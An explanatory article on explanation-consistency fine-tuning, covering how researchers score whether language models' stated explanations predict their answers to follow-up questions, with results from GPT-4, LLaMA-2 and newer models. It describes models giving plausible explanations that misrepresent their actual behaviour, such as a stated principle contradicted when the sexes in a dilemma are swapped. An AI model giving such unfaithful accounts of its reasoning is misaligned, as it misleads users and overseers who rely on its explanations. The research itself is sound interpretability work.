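# Explanation-consistency fine-tuning: training a language model so that its explanations match its answers to follow-up questions

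## What makes an explanation consistent with a model's other answers?

Explanation-consistency fine-tuning, or EC-finetuning, trains a language model so that the reasons it gives for its answers fit its answers to related questions. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, and most people encounter one as a chatbot. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Later methods, mostly from 2026, have the same aim and reward explanations that let a reader predict what the model will answer next.

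*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh et al., 2024) introduced the method with an example about birds. When asked whether sparrows can fly, a model answers yes and explains that all birds can fly. But the same model answers no when asked whether penguins can fly.

Both answers are correct, so a person who checked only the answers would find no problem. The explanation is at fault because it states a general rule that covers penguins, and the model's answer about penguins does not follow that rule. Anyone who used the rule to predict that answer would have been wrong.

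People rely on explanations in this way because nobody can ask a model every question in advance. In a conference summary of *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe a model that rejects a 28-year-old woman for a junior programming job. If the stated reason is her limited skill in Python and Java, an employer will expect the model to reject a man with the same skills. If the model would accept him, the employer now has a false belief about the model and could not discover the error from the woman's application alone.

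An explanation can mislead in this way even when every sentence in it is true. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it said no.

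### Terms

The sparrow explanation is a *post-hoc explanation*, a reason the model gives after answering. A *chain of thought* is reasoning the model writes before its answer, so that the answer can build on it. The penguin question is a *follow-up question*, a related question to which the explanation may imply an answer. Researchers also call it a *counterfactual input*, because they use it to see what the model would have done if the input had been different.

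A follow-up question can be as small as one edit to the original prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names of two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled it. If that was right, neutral names should prevent the error. With the names changed to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

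A *simulator* is a person or a second model that reads the explanation and predicts the first model's answer to a follow-up question, even if that answer would be false. For example, if the explanation says that all birds can fly, the simulator should predict that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two further qualities of an explanation that writers often conflate. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. They worry that a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend might find the accompanying explanation convincing and take it for the program's actual reasoning. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations can only measure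 plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning process directly, so they use proxies to measure how faithful its explanations are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Researchers still disagree about whether agreement with follow-up answers is a good proxy.

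### Scoring an explanation

Chen, Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures. The first they called simulation precision. Chen, Singh and colleagues renamed it *consistency*, which is the plainer word. It is the share of follow-up questions on which the model's answer matches the simulator's prediction:

consistency = (1 / |S|) × Σ 1[h(q) = m(q)], summed over every question q in S

Here S is the set of follow-up questions for which the simulator could make a prediction, and |S| is the number of questions in it. The simulator's prediction is h(q), the model's actual answer is m(q), and the bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

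Take the explanation "all birds can fly, so sparrows can fly", with four invented follow-up questions:

| Follow-up question | Simulator's prediction | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can eagles fly? | yes | yes | match |
| Can pigeons fly? | yes | yes | match |
| Can penguins fly? | yes | no | mismatch |
| Can bats fly? | cannot tell | yes | left out |

Three questions count and two of them match, so the consistency is 2/3, or about 0.67.

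The bat question is excluded from the score because the explanation doesn't imply an answer to it. A simulator forced to guess would rely on its own knowledge of bats, and a correct guess would credit the explanation with information it didn't contain. Counting the question as a failure would be no better, because it would lower the score to 0.5 for leaving a question open, and every explanation leaves nearly all possible questions open. The score is the fraction of the answers implied by the explanation that match the model's actual answers.

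The price of this rule is that an explanation can score well by implying very little. "Sparrows can fly because small songbirds can fly" is a safer statement than the one about all birds, and it tells a reader less. Hence the second measure, *generality*, which is how varied the follow-up questions are to which the explanation implies an answer:

generality = 1 − the average of a(q, r) over all pairs of different questions q and r in S

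The function a(q, r) measures how similar two questions are, from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of it. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts shared runs of words. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two sentences. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words the questions share by the number of distinct words in both, ignoring very common words. In the bird example, each pair of counted questions has three distinct words and shares one of them, "fly", so the Jaccard similarity is 1/3 and the generality is 2/3. Questions about robins, wrens and finches would get the same figure, although they cover a much narrower range of birds. Word overlap is therefore a crude measure of generality, which is presumably a reason to try other measures too.

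Deciding when a simulator "cannot tell" is harder than in the bat example. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Annotators disagreed about whether this implies an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did, since the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others pointed out that it doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to ask whether the explanation logically entails an answer, with common sense allowed. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can use chopsticks, but "Omnivores can eat meat" does not.

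Annotators then had to accept the model's claims, even false ones, and fill any gaps with true facts. For example, if an explanation gives the height of the Martian volcano Olympus Mons as 22 kilometres, and the follow-up question is whether it would stick out of the Japan Trench, the annotator looks up the trench's depth (about 8 kilometres) and predicts yes.

Filling gaps with true facts has a drawback, which the authors acknowledge. A model that wrongly classes pigs as non-omnivores could answer "no" to the chopsticks question without contradicting itself, yet it would still be scored as inconsistent. They accepted this because probing the model's knowledge before every question would take too long. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection using another of the original examples. A model reasons that a hummingbird weighs more than a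 pea, and the follow-up question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the simulator has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. A wrong prediction may therefore reflect a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a problem with its explanation.

### What the first study found

In a study first posted in July 2023, Chen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on two tasks. StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, such as whether a llama could give birth twice during a particular war. In Stanford Human Preference (SHP), the model reads an online forum post and two replies, then picks the more helpful reply. Each model gave explanations both by chain of thought and post hoc. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote the follow-up questions, ten per explanation for StrategyQA and six for SHP.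 About 59% of the StrategyQA follow-up questions and 79% of the SHP ones had an implied answer.

Paid annotators made the predictions on StrategyQA, after passing an entrance test by answering at least 9 of 11 questions correctly. On SHP the authors used GPT-4 as the simulator, after checking whether it could stand in for people. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.504 between two people, 0.486 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.339 between the older model and people. On SHP, it was 0.265 between two people and 0.296 between GPT-4 and people.

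The StrategyQA result is good evidence for using GPT-4 as a simulator. The SHP result is weaker evidence than it looks, and SHP is the task for which the study relied on GPT-4. Chen and colleagues take the SHP result as a sign that GPT-4's judgements are less noisy than people's. They may be right, but human agreement of 0.265 also suggests that people often could not tell what the explanation implied.

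A second check tested whether the score can tell a bad explanation from a good one. On StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly, it was made to explain the answer it had rejected. Consistency fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure clearly detected when the model was arguing against its own answer.

The main scores, in percent, were these:

| Model and kind of explanation | StrategyQA | SHP |
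|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, post-hoc | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 83.9 | 91.5 |

Random guessing would get about half of a set of yes/no questions right, so 80% on StrategyQA still means many wrong expectations. The authors had expected chain of thought to do better, since the answer comes after the reasoning and can depend on it, but it made little difference. Averaged over the two models, the formats differ by about one point on each task, with chain of thought ahead on one and behind on the other.

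In a test of how high the score could go, people explained their own answers to StrategyQA questions. GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions based on those explanations, and the same people's answers were compared with a simulator's predictions. People scored 91.5%, while GPT-4 scored 82.8% on the same questions. So people also contradicted their own explanations, but roughly half as often as GPT-4 did.

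GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have long been superseded, so these scores, including the 80% figure, can't be assumed to hold for current models. The procedure and some findings about how consistency relates to other qualities remain relevant.

An explanation's consistency was almost uncorrelated with its plausibility to human annotators. The annotators read a question, its correct answer and several explanations, then judged whether each explanation justified the answer: whether it was easy to understand, factually correct and complete, without merely restating the question. Every question had four explanations, one for each pairing of model and format. Across those four, the correlation between consistency and plausibility averaged +0.012 (Pearson) or +0.021 (Spearman, which uses only ranks). Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at +0.388, so the ratings were not just noise.

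Companies train chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's replies and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If raters' preferences between explanations of the same answer are unrelated to how well each explanation predicts the model's other answers, training on those preferences makes explanations more convincing without changing their consistency. Chen and colleagues conclude that optimizing for human approval may be insufficient.

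"May" is the right word because the researchers trained no model on approval; they guessed at the effect of training from a correlation among existing explanations. The consistency scores are also noisy, since each rests on a handful of yes/no questions. The 2023 preprint said that noise in neither measure could account for the weak correlation, but the published version makes that claim only for the plausibility ratings. Still, noise would be unlikely to hide a strong link between the two qualities, and the burden of proof is on anyone who expects training on approval to improve consistency.

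Generality and consistency were also unrelated, with correlations between −0.007 and +0.048 depending on the task and the similarity measure. The explanation about all birds fails, but more general explanations did not fail more often on average, so neither score can substitute for the other.

The models' explanations were more consistent on the task they found harder. The models answered 66.7% of SHP questions correctly and 75.9% of StrategyQA questions, but their explanations were 89.0% consistent on SHP and 79.8% consistent on StrategyQA. This comparison deserves little weight, because people made the predictions on one task and GPT-4 made them on the other.

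### What the simulator could have guessed anyway

A high consistency score may mean that the explanation was informative, or only that the model's answers were easy to guess. For example, a simulator hardly needs an explanation to predict that the model will say eagles can fly. The 2023 study left this problem open.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, addressed this problem in an earlier kind of test, in which the simulator predicts the model's answer to the same question that the explanation is about. To account for answers the simulator could guess anyway, they subtracted its success without the explanation from its success with it. They also had to deal with leakage, where an explanation gives away the answer. They estimated that human-written explanations do this about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Follow-up questions largely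 avoid leakage, because an explanation about sparrows does not state the answer to a question about penguins, but the simulator may still guess some answers easily without the explanation.

The remedy is a *no-explanation control*, which measures the simulator's accuracy without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure. The simulator is first given the original question, the model's answer and the follow-up question, and predicts how the model will answer the follow-up. It then predicts again with the explanation added. Any difference in accuracy is the explanation's contribution.

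A gain of ten points means more when there were few points left to win. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the most it could have been, and call the result the *normalized simulatability gain*:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a simulator is right 60% of the time without the explanation and 70% of the time with it, it gains 10 of a possible 40 percentage points. This gives a value of 0.25, meaning the explanation removed a quarter of the simulator's errors. A value of 1 means the simulator predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means the explanation made the predictions worse.

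Testing how well people predict a model's answers without its explanations can change the conclusion considerably. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, returned to StrategyQA and asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, a normalized gain of about 0.05, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. People became much more confident but barely more accurate, as we would expect if the explanations were plausible but not consistent with the model's other answers. The study was small, and the gain varied with the type of follow-up question. On questions written by GPT-3.5, people did slightly worse with the explanations.

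Mayne and colleagues used models as simulators and found larger gains. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases drawn mostly from real records, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two recorded features. Every model's explanations helped the simulators, with normalized gains ranging from 0.11 to 0.37. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the simulators' accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, a normalized gain of 0.28. These accuracies are not comparable with the 2023 scores because the simulators here had to make a prediction for every pair, including those for which the explanation had little relevance.

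These newer models still have the penguin problem. In one test case, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. For most of the models tested, 6% to 9% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. For the two smallest models, 13% and 15% did.

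The normalized gain also depends on which model is the simulator. Averaged over the models being predicted, the same kind of explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. The normalized gains were 0.34 and 0.23, because explanations add less information for a better predictor. A normalized gain of 1 is impossible, since no simulator can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions. When Qwen3-32B is the model giving the explanations, Mayne and colleagues estimate the maximum at 0.78, compared with a measured gain of 0.36.

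## How does explanation-consistency fine-tuning work?

At the end of their 2023 study, Chen and colleagues suggested training models directly on the consistency score, with a language model as the simulator. EC-finetuning, which followed six months later, is simpler because it doesn't require computing a score during training. Two other language models write examples meant to agree with a given explanation, and the model learns to imitate those examples.

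### From an explanation to a training example

The process begins with a question and an explanation of its answer, a pair that Chen and colleagues call the starter. GPT-4 reads the starter and writes ten yes/no follow-up questions. The prompt requires each question to be answerable from the starter and to make sense to someone who has never seen it.

Claude-2, a model that Anthropic released in 2023, then reads the starter with one of the follow-up questions and judges whether the starter determines the answer. If it does, Claude-2 explains the answer in as much detail as the starter allows and ends with "yes" or "no". If it doesn't, Claude-2 ends with "unknown". The follow-up questions, with their new explanations and answers, become training data for LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

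Chen and colleagues split the writing between two models because language models tend to favour their own output. They were presumably worried that GPT-4 would too readily judge its own questions answerable.

Each prompt contains worked demonstrations for the model to imitate, and several appear in both prompts. In one of these, the starter question is whether an Asian black bear can use chopsticks, and the explanation is that Asian black bears are omnivores and omnivores can use chopsticks. The follow-up question is whether pigs can use chopsticks, and the sample answer given to Claude-2 is "Pigs are omnivores. Omnivores can use chopsticks. So the answer is yes."

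If this were a training example, LLaMA-2 would receive only the question about pigs, with no mention of the bear, and would learn to produce those three sentences. Chen and colleagues tell Claude-2 not to mention the starter, which LLaMA-2 will not see. So nothing in a training example shows that it belongs to a matching pair, and LLaMA-2 never sees the two answers together. Any consistency has to come from learning to answer both questions in compatible ways.

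### Keeping to an explanation that is wrong

The demonstration uses a starter with a false claim, that omnivores can generally use chopsticks, to show Claude-2 how to handle such cases. Claude-2's instructions are to stick to the starter "even if the reasoning or claims in the starter QA are wrong".

The rule comes from the 2023 study, where it made sense because the simulator's task was to predict answers, including mistaken ones. In one of Chen and colleagues' prompts, a "robot" had answered with the claim about omnivores, and the simulator had to guess what the robot would say about pigs. The sample reply pointed out the robot's error and predicted that it would "make the same mistake" again.

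EC-finetuning trains LLaMA-2 to give that same guess as its answer. In terms of the consistency formula, the prediction h(q) is the training target for the model's answer m(q).

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with this example of a consistent answer: "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". Training on this example would teach the model to be wrong about penguins as well as about birds in general. The answer would match the explanation, so anyone who had read the explanation could predict the answer, but most people would prefer to have the explanation corrected.

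Most of the demonstrations are more sensible. If the US military does not let psychiatric patients join the Air Force, it will not let them join the Army either. If a production of Swan Lake takes 45 minutes and open heart surgery takes at least three hours, a person could watch the ballet twice before the surgery ends. Claude-2 may also add facts that the starter lacks, such as the weight of a dollar bill in the sample answer about the pea and the dollar bill. LLaMA-2 can therefore learn some of Claude-2's knowledge from these examples, along with whatever it learns about consistency.

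*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) also has a model generate statements that a starting statement implies and statements that contradict it. The method then finds the most probable consistent set of truth values and trains the model on the statements it infers to be true. If the starting statement came from the model itself, the method can label it false and discard it, whereas EC-finetuning keeps the starter explanation and requires the follow-up answers to be consistent with it.

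### Whose explanations are the starters?

The amount of false information in the training data depends on whether LLaMA-2 or people wrote the starter explanations. New examples based on LLaMA-2's explanations would repeat and extend its errors. Most explanations written by people would probably be true, and a case like the omnivores would be rare.

Chen and colleagues don't say which they used, but the StrategyQA starters probably came with the dataset, whose questions crowd workers wrote. After the demonstrations, each published prompt ends with an item for the model to work on, a question about whether mixed martial arts derives entirely from the games of the Roman Colosseum. The explanation in that item matches, word for word, the facts that StrategyQA supplies with the question. The source of the medical starters is unclear.

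The demonstrations come from a different source, the "robot" answers in the 2023 study. In one, the robot concludes that The Hague borders multiple bodies of water because the Netherlands borders the North Sea, but the correct answer according to StrategyQA is no. Because the sources differ, errors in the demonstrations don't reliably indicate how many errors the training data contained.

If the StrategyQA starters did come from the dataset, the follow-up answers in the training data fit explanations that LLaMA-2 didn't write, while the test measures whether LLaMA-2's answers fit its own explanations. For the training to help, LLaMA-2 has to learn to give explanations like those in the data, or learn more generally to answer related questions from the same facts. Neither is obvious in advance, which makes any gain on new questions more interesting.

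Human-written starters would also contain some bad rules. One explanation in StrategyQA is that the members of the rock band The Police could not perform lawful arrests because only law enforcement officers can. Many legal systems allow citizen's arrests, so Claude-2 would answer a follow-up question about them incorrectly if it stayed consistent with this starter.

### What happens to the "unknown" items?

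Chen and colleagues want Claude-2 to use the "unknown" option freely, so three of its ten demonstrations end that way. In one, the starter explains that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar, and the follow-up question is whether palm trees can. The option is necessary because GPT-4 evidently doesn't always write answerable questions, even though it is instructed to. For example, the follow-up question in the item about mixed martial arts is whether the UFC's fighting enclosure, the Octagon, is considerably smaller than the Colosseum. Most people could answer that, but not from the starter, which gives crowd sizes and no dimensions.

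Chen and colleagues don't report what they did with the "unknown" items. They probably discarded them, just as the consistency score leaves out questions to which an explanation implies no answer. The prompt's wording supports this, because it forbids mentioning the starter only when the starter settles the answer, and the sample "unknown" replies refer to the starter. If such replies had gone into the training data, LLaMA-2 would have learned to answer an ordinary question about palm trees by stating that a text it hadn't been given lacked the necessary information.

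If they did discard these items, the training gives LLaMA-2 no practice in recognizing where an explanation stops applying.

### Imitation without a reward

EC-finetuning is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model receives a question and learns to reproduce a given text. The usual quantity to minimize is:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to T

Here q is the follow-up question, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in Claude-2's explanation and answer. p is the probability LLaMA-2 gives each token, given the question and all earlier tokens. The loss falls as LLaMA-2 becomes more likely to produce Claude-2's text.

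The formula doesn't include a simulator or a consistency score, so training doesn't reward LLaMA-2 for consistent explanations or penalize it for inconsistent ones. In the main version, LLaMA-2 also doesn't supply any of the follow-up answers. The method doesn't first ask it about penguins to check whether it contradicts itself, so questions it would already answer consistently are treated the same as those it would get wrong.

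Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, list EC-finetuning among the methods most similar to their own and describe it as fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning that is consistent with an original piece of reasoning. Their method instead rewards reasoning that lets a simulator predict what the model actually answers.

The order of the training text may also matter. The sample answers give the reasons first and the "yes" or "no" last, so the explanation is a chain of thought. The example in Chen and colleagues' opening figure, however, puts the answer first. When the reasons come first, training can affect the answer through the sentences before it. For example, a model that has just written "Omnivores can use chopsticks" would naturally go on to answer "yes" about pigs.

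### When LLaMA-2 writes its own data

The model being trained can also write its own data, replacing the two models that otherwise do so. Chen and colleagues tried this only on StrategyQA, to test whether a fairly small model could improve its own consistency without help from a stronger one. LLaMA-2-13B generated the follow-up questions, answered them with the starter in its prompt, and was then trained on the results. Its consistency improved, but its accuracy fell.

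This variant is closer to training on a model's own answers, because LLaMA-2 has to fill any gaps in the starter from its own knowledge. If LLaMA-2 has learned the wrong weight for a dollar bill, its answer to the follow-up question will reflect that weight, whereas in the main version the answer reflects the weight Claude-2 has learned. The variant therefore avoids some of the problems caused by training one model on answers that depend on another model's knowledge.

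However, the training answers are not the ones LLaMA-2 gives when a user simply asks the question. Suppose it answers that penguins can't fly when asked directly, but outputs that they can when its prompt contains "all birds can fly" and an instruction to stick to that claim. The training example contains only the second answer, so LLaMA-2 in effect learns to give that answer without those additions to the prompt. A method that started from LLaMA-2's ordinary behaviour would keep the first answer and look for an explanation that fits it.

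### Two ways to remove a mismatch

EC-finetuning can remove a mismatch by changing either the explanation or the follow-up answers. Chen and colleagues give an example of each, comparing LLaMA-2 after EC-finetuning with a baseline that had only ordinary fine-tuning.

The first example is about whether a fourth season of the superhero series The Flash was on the way. The baseline model explained that the show had run for three seasons and that networks typically cancel shows after three, an explanation with a consistency of 0.00. After EC-finetuning, the model explained that the CW network had renewed the show for a seventh season, and consistency rose to 0.74.

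Chen and colleagues treat this as an example of the explanation becoming more precise. The old explanation relied on a general rule about television, like the rule about all birds, and so led to predictions about any series that had reached its third season. The new one gives a single fact about one series. But it also supports "yes", where the old one supported "no", so the model seems to have changed its answer to the original question as well as its reason.

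The new explanation probably also implies answers to a narrower range of questions. A generality score could have shown this, but Chen and colleagues don't report one for EC-finetuning. We can't tell from their example whether the training taught LLaMA-2 to explain itself better or to make narrower claims.

In the other example, the question is whether the film Age of Ultron came out after The Winter Soldier. The baseline model's explanation gave the release dates, 2015 and 2014, and the EC-finetuned model gave the same dates with fuller titles. Yet consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95. Since the explanations are essentially the same, the follow-up answers must have changed. The baseline model's answers contradicted almost everything a reader would infer from the dates. Here the explanation was true, so making the answers match it was a clear improvement.

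In a medical example from the opening figure, EC-finetuning also changes the model's answer to a follow-up question but not its explanation. The first question is whether very low blood pressure can starve the heart muscle of oxygen. The model answers yes, explaining that low blood pressure means a systolic reading (the higher of the two usual numbers) below 90, and that the heart muscle needs at least 20 to function. The follow-up question is whether this could happen to a patient with a reading of 50. Chen and colleagues expect a reader to predict "yes"; the original model answers "no", and the finetuned model answers "yes". But 50 is above 20, so a reader who treated 20 as the deciding threshold could reasonably have predicted "no". In the training data, Claude-2 determines which answer counts as consistent with an ambiguous explanation.

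Chen and colleagues do not report how often the training worked by changing explanations and how often by changing answers.

### Data, settings and baseline

The training questions came from StrategyQA and two medical question sets, MedQA and MedMCQA:

| Dataset | Subject | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | general knowledge | 1,400 | 100 | 790 |
| MedQA | medicine | 2,498 | 100 | 600 |
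| MedMCQA | medicine | 2,500 | 100 | 600 |

Chen and colleagues count four fine-tuning sets because they made two versions of MedQA. In MedQA-Sim, the related questions resemble the original ones and concern diagnosis and treatment. In MedQA-Diff, they ask about medical facts derived from the original questions, so they are less similar to them.

The sizes appear to count only the original questions, before GPT-4 added follow-up questions. Ten follow-ups for each of the 1,400 training questions in StrategyQA would add 14,000. If about 41% of those had no implied answer, as in the 2023 study, and Chen and colleagues discarded them, roughly 8,000 would remain. They don't report the actual number.

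The fine-tuning was full-parameter, which means that all 13 billion parameters could change. Methods that need less computation keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of added ones. Each update used 16 examples, and an optimizer called AdamW used the loss to calculate the changes to the parameters. Training ran on four A100 graphics processors.

The learning rate controls how large those changes are. Chen and colleagues tried 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, and kept the rate with the lowest perplexity on explanations and answers in the development set. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a value of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Choosing the rate by perplexity rather than by consistency score makes the later test more reliable, because the setting with the highest score is sometimes just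 the luckiest one.

The test also resembles the training because both use Claude-2, which wrote the training answers and is the simulator when Chen and colleagues measure consistency. LLaMA-2 therefore learns from Claude-2's interpretation of explanations, and its score depends on how well its answers match Claude-2's interpretation of new ones.

The baseline is LLaMA-2-13B after ordinary multitask fine-tuning, meaning training on a mix of data from several tasks, without the added follow-up questions. This is a fairer comparison than LLaMA-2 without fine-tuning, because both models were trained on the same kinds of question. But the EC-finetuned model was also trained on thousands of extra examples with answers from Claude-2, a stronger model. Some of its advantage could come from the extra training or from Claude-2's knowledge, rather than from learning to fit answers to explanations.

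Chen and colleagues could have separated these effects by training a third model on the same follow-up questions, with answers that Claude-2 wrote without seeing the starters. If that model turned out as consistent as the EC-finetuned model, the extra data would explain the gain. Their paper reports no such comparison.

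## How much did consistency improve, and did the gain reach unseen datasets?

EC-finetuning raised consistency by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the four training datasets and by 3.3 points on seven unseen datasets. Chen and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 10.0% and 4.5%. In the table below, the baseline is LLaMA-2-13B after ordinary fine-tuning. Each score is the percentage of related follow-up questions on which the model's answer matched Claude-2's prediction.

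| Dataset | Subject and skills | Baseline | EC-finetuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | general; facts, reasoning | 76.0 | 83.8 | 7.8 |
| MedQA-Diff | medicine; facts, reasoning | 60.8 | 73.1 | 12.3 |
| MedQA-Sim | medicine; facts, reasoning | 62.0 | 65.0 | 3.0 |
| MedMCQA | medicine; facts | 68.2 | 71.3 | 3.1 |
| *Average, training sets* | | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| BoolQ | general; facts | 72.2 | 75.1 | 2.9 |
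| Natural Questions | general; facts | 73.1 | 76.1 | 3.0 |
| MS-Marco | general; facts | 79.0 | 81.7 | 2.7 |
| OBQA | general; reasoning, common sense | 77.4 | 80.3 | 2.9 |
| MMLU-Medical | medicine; facts | 73.7 | 77.4 | 3.7 |
| PubMedQA | medicine; facts, reasoning, quantities | 79.5 | 84.0 | 4.5 |
| ARC-Easy | science; facts, reasoning | 77.5 | 80.7 | 3.2 |
| *Average, unseen sets* | | 76.1 | 79.4 | 3.3 |

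The relative figures are larger because they express each gain as a percentage of the starting score. MedQA-Diff's gain of 12.3 points, for example, is 20% of its starting score. Averaging these percentages gives 10.0% for the four training sets and 4.3% for the unseen sets. The published 4.5% for the unseen sets seems to include a second kind of follow-up question, exact rephrasings, which are in a separate table below.

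Someone who relies on explanations will care more about how often they mislead. The share of follow-up questions on which Claude-2 made a wrong prediction fell from about 33% to 27% on the training sets, and from 24% to 21% on the unseen sets.

About three quarters of the gain on the training sets came from MedQA-Diff and StrategyQA. MedQA-Diff and MedQA-Sim derive from the same medical dataset and differ in their follow-up questions, but MedQA-Diff gained 12.3 points and MedQA-Sim only 3.0. Chen and colleagues take the large gain on MedQA-Diff as a sign that the method helps even when follow-up questions are further from the original. That may be so, but LLaMA-2 had been trained on medical-fact questions of just this kind. Its consistency on MedQA-Diff also started at 60.8%, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so it had the most room to improve. And a small model can gain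 the most from Claude-2's knowledge on questions about medical facts.

The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues give standard errors, which estimate how much a score would vary with a different sample of test questions. Assuming the two models' errors are independent, the gains on StrategyQA and MedQA-Diff are more than eight times the standard error of the difference. On each of the seven unseen datasets, the gain is between 2 and 3.5 times that standard error. None of these seven gains would be conclusive alone, but consistency improved on all seven datasets. However, the standard errors don't account for differences between training runs, which can produce somewhat different models from the same data, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs.

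### How unseen were the unseen datasets?

BoolQ, Natural Questions and MS-Marco consist of questions that people typed into search engines. MMLU-Medical consists of exam questions, PubMedQA covers the findings of medical research papers, and ARC-Easy and OBQA cover mostly school science, though OBQA relies more on common sense. Chen and colleagues converted all seven to a yes/no format.

By the paper's classification, only three of the seven unseen datasets contain anything the training sets lacked: ARC-Easy adds science, OBQA adds common sense and PubMedQA adds quantitative reasoning. Those three gained an average of 3.5 points, and the other four gained 3.1. The gain was therefore no smaller on the datasets that differed more from the training data, which is encouraging for the method.

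But MedQA-Sim and MedMCQA, which LLaMA-2 did train on, also gained only about 3 points. Training seems to have produced a gain of roughly 3 points on nearly every dataset, with a larger gain on StrategyQA and MedQA-Diff. We would expect this pattern if LLaMA-2 had acquired a general habit of explaining itself consistently, but also if it had simply become better at the kind of yes/no question in the test. The subject matter changed across datasets, but the answer format, the author of the follow-up questions (GPT-4) and the simulator (Claude-2) stayed the same.

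### Rephrased questions

On the unseen datasets, Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 write exact paraphrases of the original questions and used those as follow-ups:

| Dataset | Baseline | EC-finetuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 73.9 | 72.3 | −1.6 |
| Natural Questions | 74.0 | 74.2 | +0.2 |
| MS-Marco | 72.2 | 77.6 | +5.4 |
| OBQA | 74.5 | 74.6 | +0.1 |
| MMLU-Medical | 73.9 | 80.0 | +6.1 |
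| PubMedQA | 70.2 | 81.9 | +11.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.1 | 79.0 | +1.9 |
| *Average* | 73.7 | 77.1 | +3.4 |

The average gain is about the same as for related questions, but the gains vary much more between datasets. Nearly all of the improvement comes from PubMedQA, MMLU-Medical and MS-Marco, while consistency on the other four datasets barely changed on average. Two of the three that improved are medical, like most of the training data.

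Both versions of the paper incorrectly state that every dataset improved on both kinds of question. BoolQ fell from 73.9 to 72.3, but the fall is within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that training did harm there.

The baseline LLaMA-2's answers matched the simulator's predictions less often on paraphrases (73.7%) than on related questions (76.1%). This is odd because a paraphrase ought to be the easiest follow-up question to predict. The correct prediction should just be the same answer again. Unless many of GPT-4's paraphrases changed the meaning, the model was giving a different answer to the same question about a quarter of the time.

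If so, much of the measured mismatch between explanations and answers was due to unsteady answering, and training could raise the score by making answers steadier without changing the explanations. Researchers have also pursued steadiness as a goal in itself. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) describes fine-tuning the smaller models Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on question-and-answer pairs from GPT-4, which had answered paraphrased questions most consistently. The aim was to make the smaller models steadier, and it did not involve explanations.

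### Correct and incorrect answers

EC-finetuning improved the consistency of LLaMA-2's explanations by 5.7% in relative terms when the model answered the original question correctly, but by only 1.2% when it answered incorrectly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the questions it got wrong were probably too hard for it, so it made up inconsistent claims about them.

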